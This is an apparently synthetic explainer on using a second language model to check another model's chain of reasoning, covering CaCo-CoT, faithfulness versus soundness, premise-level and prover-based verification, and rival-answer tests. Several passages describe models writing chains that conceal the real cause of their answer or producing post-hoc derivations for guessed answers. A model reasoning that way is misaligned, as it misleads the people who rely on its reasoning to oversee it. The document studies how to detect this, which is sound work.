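# Checking a Language Model's Chain of Reasoning with a Second Model

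## What a second model is asked to check

A language model can answer a question outright, or it can first write down the steps that lead to its answer. These steps form a reasoning chain, better known as a chain of thought. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) defined it as a series of intermediate steps that lead to the final output. They obtained such chains by placing a few worked examples in the prompt. Telling the model to think step by step also works. Developers can also reward a model in training for writing out its steps, so that it does so unprompted.

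One model, the reasoner, writes a chain of reasoning and an answer. A second model, the evaluator, reads the finished chain and judges whether each step is true, whether it follows from the earlier steps, and whether the steps support the answer. The evaluator can be a second copy of the same model with a different prompt. *Towards CausalGPT* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gave the two roles these names in a scheme called CaCo-CoT, short for causal-consistency chain-of-thought.

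### How a chain goes wrong

In an invented science question, an iron nail and a wooden spoon have lain in the same shaded room since yesterday, and the question is which has the lower temperature: (A) the nail, (B) the spoon, or (C) neither. The answer is C, and a good chain of reasoning for it is short: objects left long enough in a room take on its temperature; the nail and the spoon have both been there for a day; therefore their temperatures are equal.

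Suppose the reasoner writes instead that an object's temperature is how cold it feels to the hand, that iron feels colder than wood, and that the answer is therefore A. The conclusion follows from the two steps before it, but the first step misunderstands what temperature is. This is a conceptual error, in which a step relies on a false claim or a misunderstood concept.

Suppose the reasoner writes that iron conducts heat better than wood, and that the nail is therefore colder. This is an inferential fallacy because the premise is true, and explains why the nail feels colder, but implies nothing about the nail's temperature.

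A chain can also contain errors and still reach the right answer. A model might write that iron and wood conduct heat equally well, that materials that do so always have the same temperature, and that the answer is C, which is correct. Both premises are false, but a checker that looks only at the answer would give full marks. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in arithmetic. A model calculating the perimeter of a right triangle wrongly gives the hypotenuse as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, in the sum without mentioning the correction.

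Wei and colleagues read by hand 50 chains in which LaMDA 137B, a large Google model, had reached the right answer to a school mathematics problem. In 48 of them the reasoning was logically and mathematically correct, and the other two reached the right answer by luck. Of 50 chains with wrong answers, 46% were nearly right apart from a minor slip, such as a calculation error or one missing step, and the other 54% had major errors of understanding or coherence. Two lucky chains in 50 is not many, but the sample is small and the task is favourable, because faulty reasoning seldom produces the right number. Luck is more likely on a question with three options, where blind guessing succeeds a third of the time.

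An evaluator can catch the fallacy about conduction just by comparing the conclusion with its premise. To catch the error about temperature, it needs to know the correct physics, which the question does not supply. Tang and colleagues designed CaCo-CoT for questions that require such background facts, which are called knowledge-intensive questions. Their scheme consults no outside reference work, so the evaluator has to rely on what it learned in training. If it learned the same misconception, it will accept the error.

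### Two things called faithfulness

A chain is sound if every step is true and follows from the question, from stated knowledge or from earlier steps. A reader with enough knowledge can judge this from the text alone. Soundness is separate from faithfulness, which is whether the chain reflects the computation that led the model to its answer.

A chain can be sound without accurately describing how the reasoner reached its answer, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose the prompt for the nail question opens with five solved examples, and the correct option in each is C. The reasoner picks C because of this pattern, then writes the good chain about objects taking on the temperature of a room. The chain is sound, but it omits the pattern that determined the answer. Experimenters have produced this effect in real models, as Barez and colleagues recount. Now suppose a reasoner's training tied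 low temperature to a cold feel. This association leads it to pick A, and its chain gives a full and accurate account of that bad reasoning.

Barez and colleagues split the second property into four criteria. Each step should be causally relevant, so that replacing it with its negation would change the answer. The conclusion should depend on the reasoning, not on some other factor that the reasoning conceals. The chain should be complete, disclosing every factor critical to the answer, though it need not describe every internal operation. The fourth criterion is soundness. They say it is not strictly required, since a model can itself reason incorrectly, but shortly afterwards they call all four criteria "jointly necessary". The first statement is better, because if a faithful chain had to be sound, a model could not give a faithful account of its own mistake.

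Some evidence suggests that the distinction between a wrong step and an unfaithful chain matters in practice. For *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two experts labelled chains from four language models as faithful or unfaithful to the model's process. They labelled 189 of the 393 chains that ended in a wrong answer as faithful, and 185 of the 790 that ended in a right answer as unfaithful. (The paper gives the share of chains that were not both correct and faithful as nearly 40%, but these counts give 49%.) *FaithCoT-Bench* also compares two ways of prompting a language model to detect unfaithful chains. In 14 of 16 comparisons, a judge that penalised errors in individual steps matched the experts' labels less well than a judge of the whole chain, as one would expect if a wrong step and an unfaithful chain are different things.

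The labels need some care, however, because nobody can observe a model's internal reasoning directly. The experts had to work from visible signs in the text. Nearly 58% of the chains they marked unfaithful were marked for gaps, contradictions or irrelevant steps, which are faults of soundness or very close to it. Even a study meant to measure faithfulness therefore relied on soundness, which a reader can see in the text. An evaluator also has to judge faithfulness from the text.

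The literature uses "faithful" both for reasoning that is sound and for reasoning that matches the model's internal computation. Tang and colleagues use it to mean free of factual and inferential mistakes, which is soundness. Similarly, *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) counts a chain as causally faithful if each step follows logically from the steps before it, and adds a requirement of coverage, meaning that the essential intermediate inferences are present. The paper contrasts this with alignment to a model's internal computation, which is the subject of most work on chain-of-thought faithfulness. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) and *Lie to Me* (2026) both introduce the subject as the question of whether a chain represents the model's actual reasoning process. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) reserves "faithful" for reasoning that is both procedurally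 correct and causally coupled to the answer.

A claim that a method makes reasoning more faithful is nearly useless unless one knows which property the researchers measured. People often treat evidence for one property as evidence for another. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought that appeared between April 2024 and June 2025, and found that 217 based a central claim on the chain being a true account of the model's reasoning. An evaluator's finding that every step is correct does not support such a claim.

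### From one chain to a division of labour

The scheme of reasoners and evaluators grew out of attempts to improve on a single chain. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues had already trained a separate verifier to assess solutions to mathematics problems. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) used a simpler method that needed no extra training. They sampled 40 chains independently from one model and took the most common answer. This raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, another Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on a set of school mathematics problems. In 2023 Du and colleagues proposed multi-agent debate, in which several models read one another's answers and reasoning and then revise their own. In the same year, Tang and colleagues gave the models different jobs, with several reasoners producing chains and an evaluator trying to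 find fault with them.

Voting was not enough because self-consistency rests on an explicit hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning agree on their final answer more often than incorrect ones do. This is plausible for arithmetic, where different mistakes lead to different numbers, but much less plausible where a misconception is widespread. If a model's training inclines it to confuse temperature with how cold a thing feels, its chains on the nail question will tend to go wrong in the same direction, and A will win the vote.

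Adding more chains to a majority vote makes it less accurate when the chains reach the same wrong answer more often than the right one. Suppose there are only two possible answers and each chain independently has a 40% chance of being right. A majority vote of eleven chains is right about 25% of the time, and a majority vote of forty-one about 10%.

Tang and colleagues had this sort of failure in mind. They objected that good chains may be too rare to win a majority, that models in a group can share a bias, and that earlier sampling methods did not address the errors inside the chains. One of their examples is a school question whose right answer was "room", the only place among the four options (the others were clown, king and teacher). Ten samples from GPT-3.5-turbo gave the right answer only occasionally. In the CaCo-CoT run, the reasoner also went wrong, choosing none of the options,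 but the evaluator identified "room" as the only place and selected it. This is a single case chosen by the scheme's inventors, and it shows only that an evaluator can select a right answer that a vote would miss.

An evaluator can regularly catch mistakes caused by a bias only if it doesn't have that bias itself. Tang and colleagues concede that agents built on the same underlying model inevitably share biases. Asking a model to evaluate reasoning instead of producing it may improve its chance of noticing a mistake, but it doesn't add to the model's knowledge of physics.

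### What "causal consistency" means

The reasoner in CaCo-CoT works forwards, explaining the concepts in the question, breaking the question into smaller ones, and solving those to reach an answer. The evaluator then checks the chain in two ways. In non-causal evaluation, it judges each step after reading the whole chain, including later steps. In counterfactual evaluation, it compares the chain's answer with an alternative and tests whether the chain's evidence still supports the original over it. Causal consistency means that the reasoner's answer matches the answer the evaluator reaches after both evaluations.

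"Causal" here refers to the order in which steps depend on one another. One has to understand what temperature is before splitting the nail question into parts, and solve the parts before combining them. Tang and colleagues call reasoning in this order causal because they think it mirrors how people reason from what they know. They also note that a language model generates text in order, conditioning each step on the ones before. "Non-causal" then means little more than judging with the whole chain in view.

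In experimental science the word has a stricter use: a step causes an answer if changing the step would change the answer. Causal consistency does not establish this, and a small example makes the gap plain. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained small models on chains of arithmetic such as

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

where numbers wrap round at 97, so that −1 becomes 96. The first expression is the question, the second is the written reasoning and the last number is the answer. A model could produce this chain in two ways. It could compute 96 from the middle expression, as the layout suggests, or it could compute 96 straight from the question and ignore the middle expression altogether. The paper calls these stepwise and skip-step reasoning. If g(e₁, e₂) is the answer a model gives when it has question e₁ and written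 step e₂ before it, then perfect stepwise reasoning makes g depend on e₂ alone, and perfect skip-step reasoning makes it depend on e₁ alone.

Both models write the same chain, and every line is correct, so an evaluator that inspects the chain will correctly pass both. To tell the models apart, we have to change the chain. If we replace the middle expression with 40 − 19 and let each model finish, the stepwise model answers 21, while the skip-step model still answers 96.

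CaCo-CoT never changes a step of the chain and has the reasoner reconsider its answer. Its counterfactual evaluation changes the available answers and has the evaluator reconsider. If the evaluator and the reasoner end in agreement, that is some evidence that the chain's content is sound, but no evidence that any particular step led the reasoner to its answer.

Building or judging such a check involves several tasks, which follow a natural order. The reasoner has to write its steps as separate claims, since an evaluator cannot check an unstated premise. The evaluator then checks whether each step is true and supported. The next task is to challenge the chain with a rival answer or a deliberately corrupted step, because a chain can read well without ruling out the alternatives. Testing whether the answer depended on the chain requires giving the reasoner an altered chain, and is needed only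 for claims about the model's process. The builder must then combine the verdicts, which will sometimes conflict, into one answer. Finally, someone has to measure the evaluator on chains whose faults, if any, are already known, counting both the errors it misses and the good chains it rejects.

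## Writing the reasoning in steps and checking each step

CaCo-CoT prompts the reasoner to work in a fixed order. The reasoner first explains the concepts in the question, then answers a series of sub-questions, each small enough for a single step, using the explanation and its earlier answers. It then combines these into a rationale and states a final answer.

For the nail question, the explanation would define temperature and describe what happens to objects left in a room for a day. The sub-questions would be what the nail's temperature is, what the spoon's is, and which is lower. Without such a prompt, a reasoner might write only "metal is colder than wood, so A", and an evaluator would have to guess which misconception, if any, led to that answer.

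The explanation contains most of the facts not given in the question, so a conceptual error should appear there, in its own sentence. The sub-questions show the reasoner's plan. If one of them is "which object feels colder?", the reasoner has set out to answer a different question, and an evaluator can see this before reading any of the answers. The answers to the sub-questions are intermediate results, each small enough to judge on its own. Because the final answer is separate, an evaluator can notice when the reasoner works out one answer and then picks another.

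Tang and colleagues give the example of the question of whether the Twin Towers were taller than the Empire State Building, to which the expected answer was yes. A CaCo-CoT reasoner first gave 1,362 feet for the towers and two figures for the Empire State Building, 1,250 feet to the roof and 1,454 feet in total. It compared the towers with the roof and answered yes. An ordinary chain from the same model compared them with the 1,454 feet and answered no. Tang and colleagues attribute the ordinary chain's answer to invented heights, but the heights in that chain, 1,368 and 1,454 feet, both appear in chains by CaCo-CoT reasoners. The two chains differ in which height of the Empire State Building they use. Because the explanation in the first chain includes both figures, a reader can see that the reasoner had to choose between them. The evaluator approved that chain without mentioning the choice.

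The explanation seems to help the reasoner as well as the evaluator, since removing it lowered CaCo-CoT's score by about four percentage points on a set of commonsense questions. But Tang and colleagues report that errors in the early parts sometimes lead to more errors in the later ones, as one would expect, since every later part builds on the explanation.

### Judging each step with the whole chain in view

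In non-causal evaluation, the evaluator reads the finished chain and then marks each of three sub-steps true (g = 1) or false (g = 0). The chain's score is the average of the marks:

S_non = (g₁ + g₂ + g₃) / 3

The argument for letting the evaluator read the whole chain first is that a faulty step may look harmless until one sees how a later step uses it. Tang and colleagues give dependencies between steps as an example of a pattern that an evaluator might miss if it read the chain without knowing how it ended.

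The average is a crude summary because it can take only four values and treats correct sub-steps as if they could make up for a wrong one. Suppose the three sub-steps are the explanation, the answered sub-question and the rationale, and the evaluator marks the rationale by whether it follows from the other two. The chain that defines temperature as how cold a thing feels then scores two thirds, because both sub-steps after the false definition pass. The chain that infers a colder nail from better conduction also scores two thirds, because its first two sub-steps pass but its rationale doesn't follow from them. Both chains end in the wrong answer. If the aim is soundness, only a score of 1 is acceptable, and the individual marks are more useful to a builder than their average because they show which sub-step failed.

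The school question about "room", which asks "Which word is not like the others?", shows how the evaluator works. The reasoner correctly explained that the phrase means one option does not belong in the same category as the rest. Its first sub-question was what the options have in common, and it answered that they are all nouns but share no characteristic. Its second was which option is different, and it answered that this is difficult to determine and stopped without choosing one.

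The evaluator passed the explanation but rejected the answer to the second sub-question, on the grounds that the options can be told apart by category. It then tested "room" as an alternative answer, found no contradiction because clown, king and teacher are all occupations or roles, and chose "room". If the explanation passes and the other two parts fail, this chain would score one third.

The evaluator found the correct answer but misidentified the step where the reasoning first went wrong. The reasoner failed on the second sub-question because, on the first, it had denied that three of the four options share a characteristic, which they do. The evaluator never marked that denial as an error, although its own correction contradicts it, so anyone using the verdict to repair the chain would have started at the wrong step. It also named the category only after it had a rival answer, and testing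 a rival answer belongs to the counterfactual half of the evaluation. The example is therefore better evidence that a second attempt at an easy question can succeed than that reading the whole chain helps an evaluator find the faulty step.

Tang and colleagues also describe two cases in which the step check failed. In one, the question is which of two sentences contains a vague pronoun. In sentence A, Emma takes a memory card out of a camera and puts "it" in her desk drawer. In sentence B, she puts "the card" there. One reasoner chose B, claiming that "it" has no clear antecedent there, although B does not contain the word. Another reasoner chose A. The evaluator judged both chains logical and both answers correct.

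In the other case, a dictionary page runs from "garage" to "goose", and the reasoner has to say whether "guess" or "glow" is on it. Both reasoners wrongly wrote that "guess" comes before "goose" in the alphabet, and the evaluator agreed, even though the claim was short, explicit and easy to check. A good prompt can therefore make an error easy to find without ensuring that the evaluator catches it. These are 2023 models, and a current one would probably get the alphabetical order right.

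### Checking a step against its own premises

The chain about the pronoun might have failed a narrower test. The claim that sentence B contains the word "it" depends only on sentence B, and an evaluator given only the claim and that sentence would have had little to distract it. In 2023 Ling and colleagues proposed a check of this kind, in which the reasoner cites the premises of each step and a verifier checks the steps one at a time, given only the premises each step cites.

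This works well for catching faulty inferences such as the one about conduction, because the verifier isn't given any surrounding argument that could make the conclusion look better than it is.

The same verifier would accept the inference drawn from the false definition of temperature, because it checks whether a step follows from its premises and assumes the premises are true. Premises that don't rest on an earlier step therefore need a separate check.

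The verifier can also miss a fact that the reasoner did not cite. Suppose the question had also included the fact that the spoon came out of a hot oven a minute ago. A reasoner could cite the rule that things in a room take on its temperature and the fact that the spoon is in the room, then conclude that the spoon is at room temperature. The inference would be reasonable given what was cited, and the verifier would have no information about the oven. This can happen because everyday rules have exceptions, and the uncited fact may be one of them. It cannot happen in strict logic, where a valid conclusion stays valid whatever premises are added.

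In most chains, the steps do not cite their premises, so another model has to identify them. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) describes two ways to do this. In the aggregative approach, a language model reads the question and the chain up to a given step and lists all of that step's premises at once. In the dyadic approach, the model considers one pair of steps at a time and answers whether the earlier step is a valid premise for the later one. A chain of n steps has n(n − 1)/2 such pairs, so the dyadic approach needs 45 queries for ten steps and 780 for forty, while the aggregative approach needs one query per step.

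Two facts may support a conclusion only when taken together, as with the rule about objects in a room and the fact that the nail has been there for a day. A model that considers each fact alone could reasonably judge neither to be enough. The aggregative approach avoids this problem but requires the model to search the whole context without overlooking anything.

*When the Chain Breaks* (2026) uses a version of the aggregative approach. It prompts GPT-5 to find the smallest set of earlier steps on which a step directly relies, and to explain why each is necessary. The question counts as step 0, so a claim about its contents can cite it. Under the prompt, these premises should also make the correctness of the step "fully verifiable". This could cause trouble when the step is a fallacy, because no such set exists. The model should then return premises that are too weak to support the step,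 but it may instead overstate an earlier step to meet the requirement.

Mistakes in the links between a step and its premises lead to mistakes in the verifier's verdicts. The verifier may reject a good step if the model leaves out a premise, and it has to read most of the chain if the model lists too many.

### Looking the facts up

An evaluator that traces premises back far enough reaches claims that cite no premises themselves, such as the definition of temperature. Answers to knowledge-intensive questions depend heavily on these claims. CaCo-CoT's evaluator judges them using what it learned in training, but an evaluator can also check them against a document.

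Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Synergistic Multi-Agent Framework with Trajectory Learning for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks*, describe SMART, a system that uses four agents to answer requests from retrieved documents. The first agent rewrites the user's request as one or more plain queries. For a question about which of two people was born first, it writes one query for each birth date. The second retrieves a fixed number of passages for each query from a source such as Wikipedia. The third, the fact locator, identifies the relevant passages and the spans in them that contain evidence. The fourth writes the answer from those spans and cites the passages. If the fact locator finds nothing, the fourth agent answers from the model's own memory.

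Yue and colleagues trained SMART on top of Llama-2 7B, a small open model, and compared it with the larger GPT-3.5-turbo working without documents. On PopQA, a test of obscure facts, SMART answered 42.6% of questions correctly and GPT-3.5-turbo 29.3%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science exam questions, GPT-3.5-turbo did better, with 77.3% to SMART's 65.6%. These results would make sense if documents help most where a model knows little, while exam questions depend more on how it uses the facts. Accuracy on PopQA fell from 42.6% to 37.5% when Yue and colleagues left out the fact locator, the agent that sifts the passages before another agent uses them, at the answering stage.

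SMART does not check a finished chain of reasoning. Its fact locator judges passages before the answer is written, and no agent later checks whether the answer follows from the evidence. The citations show readers where to look, but an answer can cite a passage and still misrepresent it. Yue and colleagues say that language models tend to fall back on memory even when the facts are in their input. They also note that SMART, which runs through its steps only once, may retrieve too little for questions that need several facts in sequence.

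One could adapt the first three agents to check a chain. The evaluator would turn each factual claim in the chain into a query, retrieve passages, and decide whether they support the claim, contradict it, or do neither. A physics textbook would contradict the definition of temperature as how cold a thing feels. It would also confirm that iron conducts heat better than wood, so the evaluator would miss the fallacy built on that fact, because its premise is true. Retrieval checks facts one at a time, so the inferences between them need a separate check. Retrieval also works badly for claims that nobody would write down, such as that three of the words clown, room, king and teacher are roles.

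### Handing the logic to a theorem prover

A builder can check the inferences with a theorem prover instead of relying on the evaluator's judgment. A theorem prover is a program that decides whether a statement follows from others by the rules of formal logic. It works on formulas, so a language model first has to translate the sentences. "All pets are animals" becomes ∀x (pet(x) → animal(x)), which reads "for every x, if x is a pet, then x is an animal". To prove a claim, the program typically assumes that the premises are true and the claim is false, then searches for a contradiction.

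In *Beyond Correctness*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) built a checker of this kind called MATP. GPT-4o translates the premises, all the steps of the chain and the conclusion in a single pass, which helps it use the same symbol for the same thing throughout. A prover called Vampire then tries to prove each step, and separately its negation, from the premises. MATP labels the step True if Vampire proves it, False if Vampire proves its negation, and Unknown if Vampire proves neither.

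MATP then checks whether the chain as a whole proves its conclusion. It goes through the True steps in order, keeps each one that adds something to the steps already kept, and tests whether the kept steps entail the right verdict on the conclusion. This catches chains that list true but irrelevant statements. In one chain that failed this second test, GPT-3.5-turbo had to judge whether Fiona was "not big" but instead argued that Anne was big.

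Zheng and colleagues ran MATP on 10,830 chains, from ten language models answering 1,083 logic problems each. On a sample they labelled by hand, MATP's step labels scored between 84 and 94 out of 100, depending on the set of problems, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 scored between 38 and 61 when simply prompted to label the steps. The measure is macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and gives each of the three labels equal weight. Part of the gap arose because the prompted models often confused False with Unknown, which is a fine distinction. They also rejected correct steps whose justification was implicit. Models with similar accuracy could differ a good deal in how often their chains amounted to a proof, according to MATP's labels.

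MATP's weak point is the translation. MATP failed to process only about 1% of the chains from the two problem sets that use stilted, regular English, but 31.92% of those from the third, FOLIO, whose problems people wrote in more natural English. A translation counts as failed if Vampire cannot run the formulas or if its result for the conclusion disagrees with the answer key. GPT-4o then translates again, up to three attempts in all.

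On FOLIO, 96.06% of the translations ran, and 70.88% of those gave the right verdict on the conclusion. So about 28% of all the FOLIO cases ran without an error but gave a verdict that contradicted the benchmark's answer key. Zheng and colleagues found several mistakes in the key, which account for some of these mismatches. But users outside a benchmark have no answer key, and to them most of these verdicts would have looked the same as correct ones.

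The key does not prevent every mistranslation either. In one FOLIO chain, the reasoner wrote that a pet dog is a type of pet. GPT-4o translated this as "every dog is a pet", which Vampire could not prove, so MATP labelled a correct step Unknown. GPT-4o also sometimes translated "either ... or" in a way that allowed both, and sometimes dropped a fact from a sentence that contained several.

MATP can miss two other kinds of error. It tests each step against the original premises, not against the steps before it, so an intermediate claim that is provable from the premises gets the label True even if the reasoner's argument for it is bad. The second test, as Zheng and colleagues describe it, also doesn't prevent a chain from including its own conclusion among the steps, so a reasoner that merely asserted a provable conclusion would seem to have proved it.

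*Prove What You Can* (2026) closes the first gap by adding citations. The model cites supports for each derived claim, and the claim is validated only if a prover called Prover9 can derive it from those supports alone. If dᵢ is a claim and Sᵢ its cited supports, the set of validated claims is {dᵢ : Sᵢ ⊢ dᵢ}, where ⊢ means "proves". Prover9 does the same job as the verifier that sees only the cited premises, but it is a program rather than a language model.

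A bigger difficulty for knowledge-intensive questions is that a prover can use only the facts it is given. From the text of the nail question alone, it would assign the label Unknown both to the true statement "objects left long enough in a room take on its temperature" and to the false statement "an object's temperature is how cold it feels", because neither follows from the question. MATP counts Unknown steps as errors, so it would report errors in both the good chain and the bad one.

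*VeriCoT* (2025) deals with this by looking for the missing premise. When the existing statements neither entail nor contradict a step, a language model proposes premises from the question, supporting documents or common sense, such as "a father is a parent". The system discards any premise inconsistent with what it has established so far and combines the rest to try to prove the step.

The model could repair the fallacy about conduction by adding the premise that whatever conducts heat better is colder. Nothing in the question contradicts this premise, so it passes the consistency check. The inference is now valid, but the inferential fallacy has become a conceptual error. The model can convert any fallacy this way, because it can always add a premise of the form "if these things are true, then so is the conclusion". This helps if somebody then checks the new premise, since a false general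 claim about heat is easier to recognise than a gap between two sentences, but otherwise it hides the fault.

*CPUNeSy* (2026) similarly criticizes all methods in which a language model translates a problem into formal terms and a solver executes it, because they accept the result once the problem is formalized, without checking whether the source supports the premises. The language model writes those premises, and a proof is unreliable if they are wrong.

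### How finely to cut the steps

CaCo-CoT's evaluator gives each part of the chain a single mark, even when the part runs to several sentences. If the explanation of a concept contains four true statements and a false one, the mark does not show which one is false. At the other extreme, *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) requires exactly one inference per step. Each step has an identifier, a list of fewer than five premises or earlier steps, one new formula, and the name of the rule that yields it.

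Finer steps make errors easier to locate, but they also give the evaluator more chances to be wrong. Suppose an evaluator wrongly rejects 2% of good steps, and that its mistakes are independent. A flawless chain of five steps would pass about 90% of the time, but the same chain cut into fifty steps would pass only about 36% of the time. Smaller steps are easier to judge, so the error rate per step should fall, but it would have to fall roughly tenfold for the fifty-step chain to pass as often as the five-step one.

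A sensible rule is that each step should make one claim, which could be false even if the claims in the other steps are true. Splitting the chain into sentences often breaks this rule, because many sentences make several claims. MATP splits the chain this way, then discards speculative sentences by looking for expressions such as "possible" and "not necessarily". This avoids translating some sentences into awkward formulas, but it also lets a reasoner keep a false claim out of the check by hedging it.

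### What the evaluator should see

Non-causal evaluation shows the evaluator the whole chain, including the final answer. *LogicTrack* (2026) instead verifies each step before the reasoner writes the next, so there are no later steps to read. This keeps a bad step from becoming a premise for later ones, whereas a check on the finished chain finds the error after the reasoner has built on it.

Later steps can help an evaluator interpret an ambiguous one. If a reasoner writes that the nail is "colder", the next line may show whether it means colder to the touch or lower in temperature. The danger is that a fluent chain with a confident answer persuades the evaluator before it has checked anything. This seems to have happened with the two contradictory chains about Emma's memory card, where the evaluator endorsed whichever answer it had just read. But neither this single case nor the ablation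 by Tang and colleagues, which removes the non-causal evaluation entirely, can distinguish persuasion from incompetence. Testing whether reading ahead helps would require comparing it with a check of the same steps by an evaluator that cannot see what comes later.

Until someone makes that comparison for the task at hand, the cautious approach is to do both in order. The evaluator first judges each step using only the question and the earlier steps, and records a verdict. It then reads the rest and may revise the verdict, but must cite the later text that justifies the change. The final answer should stay hidden in the first pass, because an evaluator that has seen it can approve a step just because the step leads to that answer. Doing both takes roughly twice as much computation.

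### Separate verdicts for truth and support

An evaluator that gives only one mark per step will fail the last line of both bad chains about nails, so the builder will have to work out whether to correct a fact or an inference.

Separate verdicts on truth and support show that one chain starts from a false definition and the other draws an unsupported conclusion. The builder can then send the factual claims to a retriever and the inferences to a prover or a premise-by-premise verifier.

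Separate verdicts are easier to give if the reasoner keeps the two things apart when it writes. *LogicTrack* requires this by dividing each step into three parts: the context, which contains given premises and earlier verified conclusions; the explanation, which states background knowledge that the step would otherwise leave unsaid; and the new conclusion. In the good nail chain, the context would be that both objects have been in the same room since yesterday, the explanation would be the rule about objects taking on a room's temperature, and the conclusion would be that their temperatures are equal. A prover can check that the conclusion follows from the context and the explanation, which leaves only the explanation to look up.

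An evaluator also needs a way to report that it could not judge a step. MATP treats an unprovable step as an error. *Prove What You Can* leaves claims it cannot translate or prove out of the validated set but does not count them against the model, and the share of claims that remain indicates how far to rely on the result. *SymDiag* (2026) also separates translation errors from reasoning errors. If the translated program fails a syntax check, the system treats the failure as a translation error. If the program is fine but the step does not follow, the system can produce a counterexample, which is a situation where the premises hold and the claim is false. For the conduction fallacy, this would be a room in which iron conducts better than wood and the nail and the spoon are equally warm. A counterexample is more useful than a verdict of "false" alone because a person can read it and decide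 whether the system has interpreted the step correctly.

Whether to count "could not tell" as a failure depends on what the system does with an unverified chain. If the system sends the chain to a person for review, counting it as a failure does little harm. If the system throws the answer away, it would discard many good answers to knowledge-intensive questions, because so many of the steps in those answers rely on facts outside the question.

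### When the model shows only a summary

All these methods require the evaluator to have the full chain. Some developers show users only a summary of a reasoning model's chain, so outside evaluators have to work from the summary.

A second model that sees only a summary of the reasoning can still check the summary as an argument. If every claim in the summary is true and the claims support the answer, the user has a good reason to accept the answer, even if the first model reached it another way. But the verdict applies only to the summary, because the hidden chain may contain a false step that the summary omits or a good step that it garbles. This makes a gap in the summary weak evidence of a gap in the reasoning, so "could not tell" is a fairer verdict on it than "false".

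A builder can ask the reasoner for a summary suitable for checking, instead of inspecting whatever summary it produces. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, the model first reasons freely in a private section, then writes a summary with one inference per step in a formal language that the proof assistant Lean can read. The last step must match one of the answer options. The private section can be long and disorderly because nobody has to translate it.

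This design makes only the model's summary verifiable, although the paper claims it makes "the model's decision process transparent and verifiable". The model writes the formal steps after it has done its thinking, so it could produce a valid derivation for an answer it reached by guessing.

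## Challenging the reasoning with a rival answer or a corrupted step

A true step can fit several answers equally well. Iron conducts heat better than wood whether the nail is colder than the spoon or the same temperature, so this fact gives no reason to choose A over C. An evaluator that reads the chain with only the original answer can easily miss this. A builder can add a rival answer and have the evaluator choose between the two. The builder can also deliberately damage the chain and check whether the evaluator still prefers the original answer.

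### Putting a rival answer beside the original

CaCo-CoT's counterfactual evaluation uses a rival answer. It works on what Tang and colleagues call evidence, meaning the answers that the reasoners gave to their sub-questions. The procedure has five steps:

1. The program picks a rival at random from the other answers that the reasoners reached. (If they all reached the same one, there is no rival to pick.)
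2. The evaluator treats the original answer and the rival as the only two options.
3. It labels each piece of evidence true (1), false (0) or irrelevant (−1), and sets the irrelevant pieces aside.
4. It drops any remaining piece that contradicts other evidence or does not follow.
5. It answers the question again from the evidence that remains.

The score S_counter is 1 if the new answer matches the reasoner's original answer, and 0 otherwise. The evaluator accepts the original answer when

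S_non + S_counter = 2

S_non, the average mark from the step check, cannot exceed 1, so the sum reaches the threshold only if all three sub-steps pass and the answer holds up against the rival answer. If the sum is lower, the evaluator reasons again from its marks and the surviving evidence and gives its own answer.

Suppose one reasoner chose A because iron conducts heat better than wood and the nail is therefore colder, while another reasoner chose C. A good evaluator would label the fact about conduction irrelevant and the claim that the nail is colder false. That leaves no evidence for A, so the evaluator should switch to C, and S_counter would be 0.

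How easily the evaluator switches depends on where its evidence comes from, which Tang and colleagues leave unclear. Their text describes the evidence as coming from the whole group of reasoners, but their pseudocode takes it only from the chain under examination. If the evidence is pooled, the evaluator also has the second reasoner's rule that objects take on the temperature of a room, which supports C. If the evidence comes only from the first chain, the evaluator can choose C only because the argument for A fails.

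The formula for the filter in step 4 is also too strict for an evaluator to apply sensibly. It keeps a piece of evidence only if that evidence follows from the question and the two candidate answers, which would exclude nearly all background knowledge, including the physics. It also removes both members of a contradictory pair, so a true claim would be lost whenever a false one contradicted it. The evaluator is a language model following a prompt, and it presumably applies a looser standard.

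### What surviving a rival shows

The test shows only that the evaluator prefers the answer to one rival. This is much weaker than Tang and colleagues' claim that an answer which passes is guaranteed to be faithful, in their sense of resting on solid evidence. For example, the chain that defines temperature as how cold a thing feels concludes A. If the rival is B, the spoon, A wins easily because iron does feel colder than wood. Only a comparison with C could expose the mistake. A question with m options has m − 1 rivals, and CaCo-CoT tries one per evaluation.

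Tang and colleagues present an engineering example as a success, but the evaluator in it tested an easy rival. The question was which shape of beam both bends obliquely and twists under a certain load. The reasoner ruled out the rectangle and the I-beam because they are symmetrical, then went back and forth between channel steel and angle steel before correctly choosing angle steel. The evaluator tested the rectangle as the rival, though the reasoner had already ruled it out. When the evaluator got to the real choice, between the channel and the angle, it mostly asserted that angle steel is known for twisting.

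The evaluator's own bias is a bigger problem. Bayes' rule gives a standard for how evidence e should move an ideal judge between A and C:

P(A | e) / P(C | e) = [P(e | A) / P(e | C)] × [P(A) / P(C)]

The last ratio is the judge's leaning before it considers the evidence, and the middle ratio is the strength of the evidence. For the fact about conduction, the middle ratio is 1 because the fact is equally likely under either answer. A judge that initially leaned towards A by three to one would still do so after considering the fact. It would choose A, and S_counter would be 1, even though the evidence didn't favour either answer. A reasoner and an evaluator built on the same model are likely to have the same leaning, so the bias that produced the answer can also determine the evaluator's choice.

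Tang and colleagues define the evaluator's new answer as the one the reasoner would have given if its options had been different. But only the evaluator sees the new options, so a prompt like "suppose the answer were X" tests the written argument as the evaluator reads it.

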